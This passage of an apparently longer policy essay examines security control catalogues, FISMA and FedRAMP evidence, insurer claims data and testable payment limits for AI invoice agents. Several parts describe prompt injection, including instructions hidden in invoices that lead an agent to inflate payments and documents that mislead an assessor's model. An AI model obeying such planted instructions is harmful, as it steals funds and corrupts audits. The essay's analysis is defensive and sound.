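Under this control, a corrected typo in the instructions triggers the same 8,050 trials as a new model. The office can group small edits into one release to reduce the number of trials.

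**Payment limits.** The weak version is "The agent shall make only reasonable payments that serve the office's purpose". "Reasonable" is vague, and "serve the office's purpose" appeals to intent. The daily total in the rewritten version assumes that payments on the office's busiest day last year totaled $2.6 million.

> The payment system shall accept a payment request from an invoice agent only if:
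> a. the amount is at most $5,000;
> b. the amount is within the unpaid balance of an order that staff approved before the invoice arrived;
> c. the bank account is the one on the supplier file;
> d. the office has not already paid the invoice; and
> e. the two agents' payments that day, including this one, total at most $3 million.

| Determination statement | Test on a copy of the payment system |
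|---|---|
| It enforces the $5,000 limit | Request $5,000 and then $5,001, each against an order with $6,000 unpaid |
| It enforces the order's balance | Request $901 against an order with $900 left |
| It rejects orders approved too late | Submit an invoice, approve a matching order afterwards and request payment |
| It rejects other bank accounts | Request payment to the account ending in 0938 for the supplier whose file lists 4471 |
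| It rejects repeat payments | Submit one invoice twice, with an extra space in the number the second time |
| It enforces the daily total | Set the running total to $2,999,000 and request $1,001 |
| The live rules match the copy's | Compare their hashes |

The assessor can run these tests in an afternoon without using the model, by sending requests straight to the payment system. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request, so one well-chosen case on each side of a limit is good evidence. That evidence still holds if the model is replaced or behaves differently when tested.

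### Rules for the software or for the model

Requirements on the surrounding software are easy to test, so an office risks writing only requirements of that kind. If a tricked agent reports the $4,180 invoice as $4,900, the payment can still pass all the payment rules. The office would lose $720 even though an assessor would find every control statement satisfied.

A requirement on the model, such as "The agent shall request the amount on the invoice", can address that harm directly. But the evidence that the agent meets it is statistical, must be gathered again after each update, and covers only attacks someone thought to try. Someone could also lower the measured failure rate by choosing easier test cases.

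The finance office should write both kinds but rely mainly on the software rules, because they limit the loss even when they miss the attack. Suppose 100 invoices a month contain planted instructions and the agent obeys 1% of them. That one successful attack could cost $5,000 without the order and account rules, but costs $720 with them in this example. If a new attack made the agent obey 81% of the planted instructions, the monthly loss would be about $58,000 with the rules and $405,000 without them. The office can then use behavioural tests to estimate how often the remaining loss will occur and whether a new model makes it worse.

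This approach suits payments because most of the limits can be stated in advance. It is less useful for an agent that advises the public on benefits, where the harm comes from wrong advice that no simple rule can detect. An assessor must then rely mostly on tests of the model's behaviour, so the control should require each result to be reported with its sample size, the source of the attacks used, the model version and the date.

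NIST's catalogue is for every kind of organisation, so it can't name a specific component such as "the payment system". This may be one reason its draft overlay puts so much into discussion text. NIST could instead write controls with blanks to fill in. One enhancement could read "Enforce [assignment: limits] on [assignment: agent actions] in a component the agent cannot change". Another could require an organisation to test a chosen behaviour on a set number of cases after listed changes, and to suspend the agent if failures exceed a set number. Both would be testable once filled in. But an organisation could choose too few cases, such as 20, so NIST would also need to set a minimum, or require a written failure rate from which an assessor could work out how many cases are needed.

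## Whether meeting the controls makes systems safer

The finance office could pass every test in its rewritten controls without learning whether those controls prevent thefts. To find out, someone would have to compare organisations that have the controls with similar ones that don't, and count the incidents at each. Federal auditors and insurers both hold relevant data, but neither has a clean comparison.

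### Inspectors' ratings and incident counts

FISMA requires each agency's inspector general, an auditor independent of its management, to evaluate the agency's security programme every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compiles the results. In fiscal year 2022, inspectors rated the programmes of 15 of 23 major civilian agencies ineffective, according to GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). Yet officials at the same 23 agencies had authorised 95% of their 6,218 systems.

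An authorisation is therefore poor evidence of a sound security programme. This is partly by design, since an official may knowingly accept the risk of running a weak system. But many officials probably had little technical evidence, because agencies had run automated tests of the controls on only 20% of the systems and simulated attacks on only 5%.

The ratings are also unreliable. Inspectors score five areas from 1 to 5, and a 4 normally counts as effective, but they can use their own judgement to depart from that threshold. The inspector for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave its programme a 3 in all five areas and rated it effective. The Treasury's inspector rated its programme ineffective, despite scoring it 3 in three areas and 4 in the other two. GAO had already asked OMB for a more precise scale, and OMB refused.

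Reviews for fiscal year 2025 were mixed. The EPA reached level 4 on 19 of 25 measures, according to its Office of Inspector General. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* found that the Small Business Administration had policies it didn't consistently follow. Veterans Affairs failed again, with weaknesses in configuration management and other areas, though FedScoop reports that the department disputes the review.

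All these ratings measure how well an agency runs its security programme, so they can't show whether better-run programmes suffer fewer breaches. Incident counts don't show this either. According to GAO, civilian agencies reported 35,277 incidents in 2017 and 30,659 in 2022. The count for 2023 was 32,211. Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024) describes this as a rise of nearly 10%, because OMB's newer report put the 2022 total at 29,319. Against GAO's 2022 figure, the rise was 5%.

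Detection also improved in 2023, and an agency that notices more attacks will report more. If the finance office adopted all the logging controls described earlier, its incident count would probably go up. A lost laptop and a stolen database each count as one incident in the totals.

ExecutiveGov reports that officials at all 24 agencies GAO interviewed for an earlier review said FISMA had made their security programmes more effective. These officials know the programmes well, but they were judging their own work and had no agency without FISMA to compare with.

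### Insurers' claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven academic, that linked security measures at real organisations to real incidents. Much of the evidence is insurance data, because an insurer knows which customers filed claims and can check what safeguards they had. In these studies, reducing the number of ways into a system was the most effective measure, followed by installing security patches quickly.

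The insurance broker Marsh compared customers' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. A higher number in the table means a larger reduction in the likelihood of a claim.

| Safeguard | Reduction factor | Closest SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (restrictive settings, fewer services) | 5.58 | CM-6, CM-7 |
| Managing privileged access | 2.92 | AC-6 |
| Monitoring of individual devices | 2.23 | SI-4 |
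| Staff training | 1.76 | AT-2 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | SI-8 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | IA-2(1), IA-2(2) |

The CM family appears most effective on these numbers, but they are only correlations. Marsh tested each safeguard separately, so a company that hardens its servers may have fewer claims because it is careful about everything. The same problem arises in another study, where 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore locked files, so the difference is probably because the organisations that use it are better run.

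An organization's size can also obscure the effect of its controls. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, while dozens of security measurements explained only 3% more. Comparing a large agency with a small one would have the same problem.

Self-reporting weakens other results. In one survey, 80% of organisations without six basic safeguards reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those that had them. The organisations reported both their safeguards and the attacks, and those with poor monitoring may not know they were attacked.

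A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk to an individual account by 99%, yet it had the smallest effect of the 11 controls Marsh tested across whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that this is because companies roll it out inconsistently, or because Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, which fits the evidence. They also conclude that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, but the studies don't establish this because they didn't compare organisations under such a requirement with similar ones that weren't.

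Both authors are affiliated with Coalition, an insurer whose own data is in the review. They point out that the findings favour unglamorous work over products that could be sold, which is some reassurance about possible bias.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* includes no results that compare organisations that follow SP 800-53 with similar ones that don't. The closest thing to a test of a whole set of controls is a study of Cyber Essentials, a short British list of basic safeguards. Researchers drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 could affect four invented companies. The safeguards at least partly countered 98.5% of those 137. But the study assumed that the companies installed patches promptly, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

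### Effort spent on paperwork

Critics of catalogues argue that staff spend time describing security that they could spend improving it. In GAO's survey, 15 of 24 agency technology offices wanted FISMA's measures to focus more on risk and less on compliance. One office gave the example of an agency with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that don't. The agency can truthfully report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, although fewer than one device in 10,000 does. Staff could raise the score by encrypting the tenth system, but they could also raise it by registering a few more small servers that encrypt their data.

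A full catalogue is also too much for small organisations. When Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research built a security assessment for the state's local governments, it decided it couldn't reasonably apply any existing standard in full, according to its *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*.

The usual argument for a catalogue is that it gives everyone a shared vocabulary. Woods and Seymour couldn't directly compare effects across the 18 studies they reviewed, partly because each study defined its safeguards differently. Marsh's survey covered "hardening" with one broad question, while academic studies looked at particular steps such as closing unused network ports. If insurers recorded safeguards by control number and parameter value, researchers could pool the claims and learn which settings matter. This benefit is mostly unused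 so far, and it is a better reason to keep careful records of which safeguards are in place than to write long descriptions of them.

### Controls that lag behind attacks

Attackers can change methods in a week, while a catalogue takes months or years to revise. Woods and Seymour note that none of the controls they reviewed would stop a faked video of a company's chief executive, because the person faking it doesn't need to break into anything. Similarly, an attacker who hides an instruction to an AI agent in an invoice doesn't need to break in.

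Rigid rules can also misdirect effort. Only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so an organization required to patch everything within a set number of days would spend most of its patching effort on flaws that attackers never exploit.

Patching and hardening have been standard advice for decades and still top the rankings. Many organisations haven't done either yet, so a minimum standard can help them even if it is years behind the newest attacks. But the standard has to be enforced, and the federal record on enforcement is poor.

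In December 2024, CISA ordered civilian agencies to adopt a set of secure cloud settings by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted every setting. By February 2026, 78 still had not. The missing settings included multi-factor authentication and blocks on outdated ways of signing in. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply.

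The count is strict, because an agency that missed one setting fails along with an agency that missed them all. Even so, the rules were mandatory and had a deadline, and most agencies broke at least one. NIST's overlays for AI will be voluntary by default, so there is little reason to expect better compliance with them. One benefit of the order was that its settings were specific enough for an auditor to count the agencies that had failed.

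### False confidence

Passing an assessment can make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. ProPublica describes an extreme case involving Microsoft's GCC High cloud service, which handles sensitive government data. In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts that data as it travels. Reviewers never received the detail they wanted, and in late 2024 they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government was already using it.

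The outside assessors hadn't prevented this. Microsoft hired and paid them, as FedRAMP's rules allow. According to a former reviewer, two of the firms privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, says it stands by its official assessment. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

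Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, called the episode "security theater". He now works for the Center for Internet Security, which publishes its own catalogue, so he was hardly rejecting catalogues in general. Reviewers noticed that they couldn't verify GCC High's encryption, and the programme then approved the service without an answer. The case doesn't show that the encryption was faulty. A rule that stopped agencies from deploying a service before its review was finished might have helped, but dropping the encryption control wouldn't have.

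Defenders of controls reply that even when controls fail to prevent harm, they leave records that help people find out what happened. Two GAO reviews of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration initiative whose teams received access to agency systems, support this. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that, over about three months, DOGE staff had entered any of the systems they had requested access to. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) reports that it couldn't determine the extent or level of the teams' access at four other agencies because those agencies didn't provide enough information. Two more agencies didn't say which systems DOGE teams had used.

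The difference matters to anyone whose data was in those systems. But a logging control only ensures that a record exists, and the agency can still withhold it. The finance office should therefore decide in advance which outsiders may demand the agent's logs.

### What an authorisation costs

GAO's *Federal Authorization Program Usage Increasing, but Challenges Need to Be Fully Addressed* (2024) found the actual costs of FedRAMP authorisation unclear. Estimates from providers and agencies ranged from "tens of thousands to millions of dollars", according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. MeriTalk reports that GAO wants OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, to collect consistent cost data. Without such data from before the reforms, it will be hard to show that the reforms saved money.

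There is more evidence about how long authorisation takes. Authorisations took one to two years in late 2024, and GCC High took nearly five. FedRAMP 20x is meant to cut this by up to half, but GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) reports that figure as GSA's goal, not a result. The first full Class C certification came about two months after the path opened to that class. This is promising, but the two months exclude the time the provider spent building its automated checks, and the first provider to be certified may be unusually well prepared.

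Faster approval could also mean lighter review. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp, but GSA says it has stronger oversight than before.

A quick authorisation makes later monitoring more important, and agencies are weak at that too. GAO checked eight cloud systems at four agencies and found full continuous monitoring for only three. The agencies didn't always review the reports that providers sent them. Eight systems are too few to represent the government, but the finding is a concern for 20x because it gives agencies much more data to read.

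### What carries over to agents

NIST hasn't published its overlay for AI agents, so no study has compared agents running with and without it. Most of the extensions from other bodies are too new to have a track record.

Such a study would need to be large. If one invoice agent in ten suffered a successful theft each year and an overlay halved that rate, researchers would need about 435 agents with the overlay and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 102 agencies in the CISA review would provide far too few agents if each ran one. Insurers are better placed, since they could ask thousands of customers which limits they put on their agents and then compare their claims.

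For now, the nearest evidence comes from tests of single safeguards and from claims data. Tests of safeguards such as Patil's permission service show that fixed rules reliably stop the attacks they were written for, but the people who built the safeguard usually wrote the attacks as well. Claims data reflects real attacks, but on ordinary computer systems. Its main lesson, that systems with fewer ways in have fewer claims, probably applies to agents, because removing a tool also removes every attack that needs it. The size of the effect won't carry over, so the 5.58 figure can't be used to predict how much safer CM-7 would make an agent.

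The puzzle over multi-factor authentication seems the most useful warning. Even if a payment limit works perfectly on the domestic agent, an attacker can exploit the foreign agent if nobody applied the limit there.

### AI-written evidence

A security plan for a federal system may describe hundreds of controls, so preparing one is an obvious use for a language model, which can draft the text, check it against the live settings and point out contradictions. An ordinary program can catch a wrong setting in the draft, but errors in descriptions of how staff behave are harder to find.

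Models can also assess evidence, but their accuracy figures can be misleading. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 determination statements, 100 of which the assessed system doesn't meet. The model catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so it is 94.5% accurate. Marking every statement "satisfied" would be 90% accurate but catch no failures. Buyers learn more from the share of real failures the model misses, which is 10% here, and from knowing whose systems the vendor used to measure it.

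An assessor's model, like an agent that reviews logs, is exposed to prompt injection because the organisation under assessment supplies the documents it reads. A person should therefore check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

A dispute over Delve, a compliance automation company, shows how much harm unreliable evidence could do. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an anonymous post, accused the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The allegations concern SOC 2 reports, in which auditors describe a company's security controls, and certificates for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Delve's chief executive denies the allegations and calls them "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. If they are true, customers who relied on the certificates may be liable for the consequences, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose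 Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Corporate Compliance Insights adds that a SOC 2 report is not evidence of anything if it was written before anyone gathered evidence.

A detailed and consistent plan used to be modest evidence that its writer had studied the system, because faking one well took work. A language model can now produce such a plan in minutes for a system that nobody has examined, so detail and consistency are now much weaker evidence.

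A signed statement of compliance is still some evidence of security, because the signer can be punished for lying. The Justice Department has announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map how its products fit together. The diagrams missing from the GCC High review therefore suggested that the company might not fully know where its data was encrypted. Reviewers could lose that warning sign, because a vendor in the same position today could have a model draw a clean diagram of every service by the end of the day. To verify the diagram, a reviewer would have to send a message through the system and check whether it was encrypted at each server.
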